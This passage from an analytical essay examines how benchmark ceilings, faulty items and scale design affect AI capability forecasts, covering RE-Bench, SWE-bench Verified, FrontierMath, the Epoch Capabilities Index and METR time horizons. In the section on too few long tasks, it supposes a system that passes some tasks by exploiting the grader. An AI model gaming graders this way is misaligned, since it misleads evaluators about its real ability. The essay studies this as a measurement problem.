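In the example this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. After the conversion, a sample of failures gives a more precise estimate than a random sample of the same size. Finding 20 faulty items among 50 failures puts the ceiling between about 78% and 89%, compared with 71% to 92% for the random sample.

This calculation leaves out faulty items that the system passed, because they haven't lowered its score. To estimate the ceiling for a system that hasn't seen the answers in training, auditors would also have to sample the passed items.

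### RE-Bench and its four ceilings

A ceiling can also be uncertain even when no item is flawed. METR's RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as making code run faster. The code supplied at the start scores 0, and a solution by human experts scores 1. Systems can score above 1, but nobody knows exactly what the highest possible score is on each problem.

The forecasts behind the AI 2027 scenario include one of the few published examples of a benchmark ceiling expressed as a probability distribution. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) forecast when AI systems would saturate five of the seven RE-Bench problems, defining saturation as an average score of 1.5. They fitted a logistic curve to the best scores and treated its upper limit as uncertain, drawing it from a bell curve centred on 2.0 whose standard deviation was 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 in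 2026.

They reported that moving the limit by 0.25 shifted the date by about half a year, which they considered a small effect. In December 2025 they added that the effect is small only within the range they had tried. With a limit just above 1.5, the date would be much later, and with a limit below 1.5 it would never come. About 2% of the draws from their distribution are below 1.5.

Their choice of 2.0 is also debatable. Their distribution gives only about a 1 in 11 chance that the limit is 1.67 or lower, but 1.67 is the average of the midpoints of the benchmark makers' own estimates. Pimpale and colleagues used 1.67. *AI 2025 Forecasts*, AI Digest's update on a survey of predictions for AI scores at the end of 2025, puts the maximum at around 2.0. In a later review of that survey, Epoch AI averaged the listed maximum for each problem and got 1.82. For *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI had set 100%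 at a score of 1.5 and expected this to matter little because systems were not yet near saturation.

By the end of 2025 it mattered more. The best score had risen from 0.61 to 1.13 in a year. Extending that pace in logits gives these dates:

| Assumed maximum | Ability gained in 2025 (logits) | Time from the end of 2025 to a score of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.09 | 9 months |
| 1.82 | 1.18 | 11 months |
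| 1.67 | 1.29 | 13 months |
| 1.5 | 1.49 | never |

If the maximum is 2.0, the score would reach 1.5 in autumn 2026, as Lifland and Jurkovic predicted. If the maximum is 1.67, the score would reach 1.5 in early 2027, and their forecast would narrowly fail. These dates are rough because each depends on two scores, and the score of 1.13 covers only five of the seven problems. The average maximum for those five may differ from the average for all seven.

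### How forecasts for 2025 turned out

AI Digest's survey attracted 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected fast progress. The table compares their median forecasts for five benchmarks with those of Pimpale and colleagues, who forecast scores for January 2026. The results are the best scores at the end of 2025, as given in Epoch AI's review:

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, plain scaffold | Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffold | Survey median | Result |
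|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | – | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | – | – | 40% | 40.7% |

A forecaster who sets the ceiling too high will tend to forecast too high a score. That mistake can't explain the results for Cybench or OSWorld, or the low RE-Bench forecast by Pimpale and colleagues, because systems did better than expected on all three benchmarks.

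Those misses have other likely causes. Pimpale and colleagues took their RE-Bench scores from METR, which had put little effort into getting the best out of the models, and they warned that this might make their forecast too low. Their method also left out the gains from letting models reason for longer. On Cybench, some survey respondents expected developers to hold back high scores, since a strong result could suggest that a model was dangerous. Others thought the tasks were hard and made their forecasts without extending the existing trend.

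Part of the difficulty with OSWorld is that Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers also replaced or altered most of the tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, two of the group's own staff did worst on the RE-Bench question, where they had predicted faster progress. But a score of 1.13 is well below every estimate of the maximum, so the ceiling is unlikely to be the main reason they overestimated.

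### The miss on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the only benchmark in the table where a low ceiling could explain a clear forecasting error. Pimpale and colleagues assumed a ceiling of 100%, and their forecast was about 6 points too high. In the worked example, lowering the ceiling from 100% to 85% also reduces the forecast by 6 points, so an effect of this size is plausible.

Epoch AI doubted that faulty tasks had capped scores at about 80%. It estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks were faulty and noted that, in its own runs, at least one model had solved 87% of the tasks. The 87% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because models can pass some faulty tasks by luck or from memory. OpenAI's later audit implied a ceiling of 83.6%, in which case a model would have to pass some faulty tasks in these ways to reach the survey's median of 88%.

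OpenAI announced o3, with a score of 71.7%, while the survey was still open, and about two thirds of the respondents made their forecasts after that. Some respondents expected scores to approach a limit of about 90%. Measured in logits from o3's score, the median forecast required this much progress:

| Assumed ceiling | Gain needed to reach 88% (logits) | Gain achieved (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.06 | 0.51 |
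| 90% | 2.42 | 0.82 |
| 83.6% | impossible | 1.60 |

If the ceiling is 90%, a score of 88% means solving 98% of the sound tasks. Anyone who accepted that ceiling and still forecast 88% was expecting more than twice as much progress as the raw scores suggest. In that case, the forecast missed mostly because progress was slower than expected. If the ceiling is 83.6%, progress was fast, and the forecast failed because the benchmark had almost no room left.

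Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. A system scored 93.9% in April 2026. Their forecast of the published score was good, but if OpenAI's audit is right, the system must have passed many faulty tasks to reach that score.

The choice of scaffold affected the forecasts more than any plausible ceiling would. The two forecasts for January 2026 differ by 33 points only because one assumes a plain scaffold and the other the best available. With the plain scaffold, Pimpale and colleagues didn't expect a score of 90% until January 2028.

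How slow progress looks against a forecast also depends partly on which published score is used as the starting point. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* calls progress on SWE-bench Verified surprisingly slow, because AI 2027 had predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 and the best score was 74.5%. Measured in logits, systems made about a seventh of the expected gain, whether the ceiling is 90% or 100%. But another account puts the best score in April 2025 at about 64%. From that score, with a ceiling of 100%, systems made more than two fifths of the expected gain.

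### An accurate forecast with the wrong ceiling

The FrontierMath forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Epoch AI's reviewer was surprised that the score wasn't higher. He had thought 75% a reasonable forecast because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half were at graduate level. He later suggested that these difficulty levels were a poor guide to what AI systems can solve, and that he had read too much into o3's sudden jump from 2% to about 25%.

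The 2026 audit adds a simpler explanation. If systems could not match the faulty answer keys, the highest possible score on that version was about 57%, and a score of 40.7% meant solving about 71% of the sound problems. In that case, his forecast of 75% was far too high for the score but close to the systems' actual ability. The survey's median was right about the score, but anyone who took it to mean that systems would solve two fifths of such problems greatly underestimated them.

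Forecasters can't account for a ceiling error by widening their intervals around the score, because the error changes what the score means. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of the respondents' 80% intervals contained the result, close to the intended share, but those intervals described uncertainty only about the published number.

### Telling a ceiling from a slowdown

A forecaster who excludes high scores to allow for an unknown ceiling may have almost nothing left to fit, since few models ever hold the record on a benchmark. In the worked example, excluding one score leaves only two, which is too few to tell whether the pace is changing.

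Pimpale and colleagues ease this problem by using only record-holding models to estimate how fast Chatbot Arena ratings rise, but all available models to fit the curve from rating to benchmark score. The weaker models then supply many of the middling scores. This works only if record-holding models and other models with the same rating would get the same score. Another option is to keep the high scores but give them less weight because they carry less information.

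A more serious objection to free ceilings is that they can make a real slowdown in ability look like a ceiling effect. Suppose the score in the example is 66% at month 18. If the ceiling is 70%, that score matches the forecast exactly. If the ceiling is 84%, the value from the random sample, the forecast was 71%, and ability has risen at only about half its earlier pace. A curve with a free ceiling, fitted to all four scores, would level off in the low 70s and show hardly any slowdown.

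The opposite mistake is to treat a fitted limit as evidence that ability is about to level off. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve, with an upper limit estimated from the data, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. METR had found exponential growth in these horizons, which have no fixed maximum. The logistic curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow.

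The curve fits the past horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340. But it has an extra parameter, and METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so it was minimising a different error. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone can't rule out either view and that they aren't offering a rigorous forecast. When they gave reasoning ability its own curve, the steepest point came a year later, in June 2026.

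Later measurements don't fit the first curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5 was released two months after the first curve's steepest point and has a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January 2026 table, so the curve should level off at roughly seven hours at most. METR has since measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

A forecaster can guard against both mistakes by writing down a range of ceilings, and the evidence for it, before the next scores come in. In the example, the random sample gave a range of 71% to 92%. A ceiling in the low 70s is barely inside that range, so a score of 66% at month 18 would suggest a real slowdown. Checking another 50 items would test this better than adjusting the curve.

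## Scales built to outlast single benchmarks

A forecaster who doubts a benchmark's ceiling can also use a scale that doesn't depend on any one benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per system. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* presents it as a way to track longer-term trends and perhaps notice changes in the pace of progress. METR's time horizon instead measures how long a task a system can complete. Neither scale has a maximum, but both rely on tests that can contain faulty questions and run out of hard questions.

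### How joined benchmarks work

The method behind the index comes from Ho and colleagues. It gives each system a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assumes that

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic curve. A system should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise around that point. The formula has the same shape as the item curve in item response theory. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks because many benchmarks have no published results for individual items.

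Systems that have taken several benchmarks link those benchmarks on a common scale. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1, and one system scores 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. Its capability is then 2 logits above the difficulty of the easy test and 1 logit below that of the hard test, so the hard test is 3 logits harder. If a second system takes only the hard test and scores 73%, its capability is 4 logits above the difficulty of the easy test. It would have scored 98% on the easy test, too close to the top for a precise measurement. The method can also compare the second system with one that has taken only the easy test.

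The scores determine only relative positions, so the index fixes a zero point and a unit by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. One is WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and the other is ARC-AGI. The last row assumes that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the pace since September 2024:

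| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points from a score of 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time the frontier needs for that | 2.5 years | 11 months |

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 systems and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairs, so some benchmarks are only weakly linked. In Epoch AI's data from 2025, only five systems had scores on both GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME, a test of competition mathematics. They scored 82 to 92% on the first and 1 to 7% on the second. GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini were one point apart on GSM8K but about 2 logits apart on the harder test. Such scores are poor evidence of how much harder one test is than the other, so the index has to link the two through benchmarks of intermediate difficulty.

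Because the index fits all the data jointly, new results can also change the scores of older systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 142.5 in the 2025 data and 146.9 in Epoch AI's September 2026 table, a difference equal to almost four months of progress at the frontier. Part of the increase may have occurred because the index now uses each system's best score across different settings.

Still, the combined scale captures information that single benchmarks miss. Ho and colleagues used their capability estimates to predict METR's time horizons and explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. They had enough data to repeat this with 18 of the 38 individual benchmarks. The median of those explained 62%, and SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average.

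### What a capped benchmark does to the index

The formula's upper limit is 100%, even when a benchmark's real ceiling is lower. Ho and colleagues suggest that users deal with high error rates by choosing better benchmarks or giving better benchmarks more weight.

The constructed series from earlier can show how much a ceiling distorts a fitted curve. The benchmark has a ceiling of 90%, a true slope of 1 and a true difficulty of 0. The systems' abilities run from −2 to 3 and are assumed to be known from other tests. If a forecaster fits a curve that has to reach 100%, the best fit has a slope of about 0.8 and a difficulty of about 0.3. This makes the benchmark appear harder than its sound items are, and worse at separating systems.

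The next table shows what ability each score would imply on its own, first with the true slope and difficulty and then with the fitted ones:

| True ability | Observed score | Implied ability, true slope and difficulty | Implied ability, fitted slope and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10.7% | −2.1 | −2.3 |
| 0 | 45.0% | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 79.3% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 85.7% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 88.4% | 2.0 | 2.8 |
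| 5 | 89.4% | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The fitted slope partly makes up for the ceiling, because a flatter curve converts a given score to a higher ability. This works well up to an ability of about 2. But even a perfect system would score only 90%, which the fitted curve converts to an ability of 3.0, so no system's estimate on this benchmark can be higher than that. The flatter curve also slightly underestimates the weakest system's ability, even though the ceiling hardly affects its score.

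Harder tests can correct most of the remaining error. Suppose the system with a true ability of 3 also takes an equally noisy but sound test with a slope of 1, and scores 50%. In a least-squares fit like that of Ho and colleagues, adding the capped test lowers the system's estimated ability by less than 0.05 logits. The capped test has little influence because its curve is nearly flat at that level. Joining benchmarks therefore reduces the ceiling problem, as long as the best systems still get middling scores on some of the tests.

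Even a scale that combines many benchmarks loses precision when the hardest tests are nearly solved. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates how precisely a single score determines a system's ECI. A score of 50% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath corresponds to an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75 points, and a score of 95% corresponds to 176, give or take 4. Those figures assume a ceiling of 100%. If the ceiling were 97%, a score of 95% would correspond to about 180.5, a difference of about four months of progress.

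The published intervals also widen towards the top of the scale. In Epoch AI's table, the 90% interval is 2.8 points wide for o1, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5. This is partly because the index measures every system relative to two fixed ones, so uncertainty grows with distance from GPT-5. It is probably also because fewer tests are still hard enough for the newest systems.

### Known error rates and the revision of November 2026

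Epoch AI corrects for faulty items before it fits the curve, where it knows how many there are. According to its *Included benchmarks*, it rescales scores so that guessing counts as 0 and the highest possible score counts as 1. For the first version of FrontierMath, it uses error rates of 43% for Tiers 1–3 and 40% for Tier 4. If a system has scores on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the score from the corrected version in the fit.

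On Tier 4, this means dividing scores from the first version by 0.6. Nearly the same rule came close to predicting two systems' scores on the corrected version, because systems' answers almost never match the incorrect ones in FrontierMath's answer key.

The correction would work badly for GSM8K, where about 9% of the items are faulty but the ceiling is still about 98%. Dividing GPT-4's score of 92% by 0.91 would give 101%, while dividing it by 0.98 gives 94%. The current version of the index caps scores at 99.9%, so the 101% would be converted to 6.9 logits, compared with 2.7 for a score of 94%. To make the correction, Epoch AI would need to know how often systems match the faulty answer keys, as well as the error rate.

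Many benchmarks also lack an agreed error rate. The index includes SWE-bench Verified, whose two main audits disagreed, and Humanity's Last Exam, where more than a quarter of the questions remain uncertain.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates the latest revision of the index to 4 November 2026 and credits it to Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry. The new version uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values rather than a single best estimate for every capability, difficulty and slope, and for the noise in each benchmark. Epoch AI describes the resulting uncertainty estimates as better justified.

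The model's curve still runs from 0 to 100%, with no parameter for a lower ceiling. If a benchmark has an unknown share of faulty items, the published interval doesn't include that uncertainty.

The revision also changes how much the index trusts high scores. If μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise level, Epoch AI now assumes that

standard deviation of the score = 2σ_b√(μ(1−μ))

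The standard deviation equals σ_b at an expected score of 50%, but falls to 0.44σ_b at 95% and 0.2σ_b at 99%. This is more realistic than constant noise, which *A benchmark is a sensor* assumed for simplicity while warning that real scores vary less near the ends of the scale. With the new formula, a score of 95% on Tier 4 would determine a system's ECI to within about 1.7 points instead of 4.

The extra precision is real only if the assumed ceiling is correct. If the ceiling were 97%, the estimate would still shift by 4.5 points, which is now more than twice the stated error.

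Smaller noise also makes chance a less plausible explanation for a low score caused by an unknown ceiling. If a benchmark has a noise level of 10 points and a ceiling holds a system at 90% when the model predicts 99%, a score that low would occur about 18% of the time under constant noise, but about 1% of the time under the new formula. The fit then has to account for the low score in some other way, such as a lower capability for the system or a flatter slope for the benchmark. In the earlier example with one capped test and one hard one, the capped test would lower the strong system's estimate by about 0.1 logits, roughly twice as much as before.

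Another new rule gives some protection by guaranteeing that some scores come from the informative part of the curve. A system used to need scores on at least four benchmarks, but now at least four of its scores must be between 10 and 90% after rescaling. Epoch AI therefore has to keep adding hard tests, because a future system that scores above 90% on all but three of its benchmarks would get no ECI.

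### METR's time horizon and broken tasks

METR's scale measures difficulty by how long a task takes a human expert. The original study, as Ge and colleagues summarise it, tested 28 models on 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For each model, METR fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons by release date, which corresponds to exponential growth. The original slope meant that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019.

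A time horizon is less sensitive to faulty tasks than a score near 100% is. Suppose that a system has a true horizon of one hour and that its success falls by one logit each time the task length doubles. It then succeeds on 73% of half-hour tasks and 88% of 15-minute tasks. If some tasks of every length are broken and no system can pass them, its observed success rate reaches 50% and 80% at shorter lengths:

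| Share of tasks that are broken | Length at which it passes 50% | Length at which it passes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 5% | 56 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10% | 51 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 15% | 47 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 20% | 42 minutes | never |

With 10% of the tasks broken, the 50% horizon is too low by a factor of about 1.2 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 1.6. For a ceiling c and a required success rate r, the factor is

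((1 − r)/(c − r))^0.69

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. The 80% horizon suffers more because 80% is closer to the ceiling. These factors describe where the observed success rate crosses each level, and the result of a fit also depends on the mix of task lengths. A logistic curve that has to reach 100%, fitted to tasks from an eighth of the horizon to four times the horizon, gives nearly the same two factors.

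If horizons double every four months, a factor of 1.2 amounts to about one month of progress and a factor of 1.6 to less than three. More importantly, if the share of broken tasks is the same at every length, the error is the same for every system, so it lowers the whole trend line without changing its slope. A ceiling on an ordinary benchmark does more harm because it understates the abilities of the newest systems most.

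Broken tasks can still distort the trend if they are more common among long tasks, which have more places for a specification or grader to go wrong. If 5% of short tasks were broken but 30% of the longest ones were, early systems' measured horizons would be too low by a factor of 1.08 and the newest systems' by a factor of 1.9. The trend would understate progress by about three months, which could look like a slowdown.

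Broken tasks can impose a maximum on a scale that has none in principle. If the share of broken tasks rises with task length and reaches one half at 16 hours, even a perfect system would pass only half the tasks of that length, so no system's measured 50% horizon could exceed 16 hours.

The choice of statistical model can matter more than the broken tasks. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses the newer version of METR's data with a Bayesian model from item response theory, and claims that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. It accepts the main finding of the simpler method, which gives a doubling time of about four months on this data. In March 2026, METR corrected one of its modelling assumptions, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or a little over one month of progress at that doubling time.

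### Too few long tasks

METR's scale also depends on having enough long tasks. METR reported a result of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and considers longer measurements unreliable with its current tasks.

The fewer tasks there are near the horizon, the wider the uncertainty. Suppose only ten tasks, each about 16 hours long, provide useful information, and a system passes five. The standard error of that success rate is 16 percentage points, or 0.63 logits. If the log-odds of success fall by one logit each time task length doubles, the 95% interval for the horizon runs from about 7 to 38 hours. With 100 such tasks at the same success rate, it would run from about 12 to 21 hours.

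If the system passes all ten, the data put no upper limit on its horizon, just as a perfect score on an ordinary benchmark puts no upper limit on ability. The forecaster can still get a number from the curve by assuming how steeply success falls beyond the longest tasks, but that number then comes from the assumption.

With so few tasks, how evaluators count cheating can also change the result. Suppose a system honestly passes four of the ten long tasks, fails three, and passes the other three by exploiting the grader. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the exploited tasks are excluded, and 70% if every pass counts. At one logit per doubling, the highest resulting horizon is 2.4 times the lowest, a difference of about five months of progress. METR said its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

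### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Horizons have no fixed maximum, so they seem well suited to showing whether progress is levelling off. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data and concluded that it might be, because the curve was steepest in June 2025. They report that METR had also tried an S-curve, but that its steepest point was far in the future.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that the fits measure error differently. METR's main trend line uses a logarithmic scale, on which a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model, but Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. If a curve gives 4 minutes for a model with a 2-minute horizon, the error is 2 minutes. If it gives 140 minutes for a model with a 160-minute horizon, the error is 20 minutes, so the squared error is 100 times as large even though the estimate is proportionally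 much closer. A handful of recent models therefore determines most of their curve.

The result for Claude Mythos Preview is strong evidence against that curve, which implies a limit of at most about seven hours. The result is at least 2.2 doublings above GPT-5's 214 minutes and came about eight months after GPT-5's release, which means one doubling every 3.7 months or less. METR's original trend, with a doubling time of seven months, also predicted too little growth, since it would have raised GPT-5's horizon to only about eight hours in that time.

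Ge and colleagues proposed a second model that is harder to test. It treats a system's horizon as the product of two abilities, one from the base language model and one from training in step-by-step reasoning, each following its own S-curve. They prove that a product of several S-curves with staggered turning points can keep growing roughly exponentially until the last one flattens. Under this model, steady growth continues only if new breakthroughs keep arriving.

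Some evidence suggests that reasoning gave progress a separate boost. Epoch AI finds that the frontier of its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such training. Ho and colleagues looked for changes of pace using a method that took no information about reasoning, and found that growth nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year on their scale. However, that was a few months before the first reasoning models came out, and the method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

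Neither finding shows that the boost from reasoning is ending. The second model's reasoning curve was steepest in June 2026, and its forecast stays close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026. The result for Claude Mythos Preview predates that, so it can't show which forecast is right afterwards. The measured horizon was already higher than the original trend implied, but a later S-curve with a higher limit could also fit it.

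*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reaches a similar conclusion by fitting four models to the data. The models fit past results about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely. Limits are usually hard to estimate from early data for this reason, even if every task is sound.

The index provides a partly separate check. Its record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, and then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 15 points a year in both periods. Given the interval for Claude Fable 5, the rate in the second period could have been from 11 to 19 points a year.

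When the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, according to Epoch AI. The index gained 15 points in the year after June 2025. If horizons had passed the steepest point of an S-curve that June, they could have doubled only once more, so the index should have gained only about five points from then on.

This evidence has weaknesses. The rate of five points per doubling may have changed since the launch. METR's time horizons are also one of the 59 benchmarks in the index, so the two scales are not fully independent. And equal steps on the index represent equal gains in capability only if the logistic formula is right. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted scores about as well. The two shapes differ most near the ends of the scale, where a ceiling would also affect scores.

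A forecaster can easily mistake the limit of METR's tasks for a limit of ability. Suppose five successive systems have true time horizons of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, but the tasks can't measure anything above 16 hours. If the forecaster records the last three results as 16 hours, growth will appear to stop abruptly. Recorded as "at least 16 hours", the same results are equally compatible with continued doubling and a real plateau just above 16 hours, and only longer tasks can show which is correct.

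If systems then fail those longer tasks, an evaluator still has to check that the tasks are possible. The human timings help, because a task must be possible if a person has completed it and the grader has accepted the result. But confirming one 64-hour task this way takes a person 64 hours.

Models can also have limits in ability that neither scale would show. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the two highest on its index, but none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.
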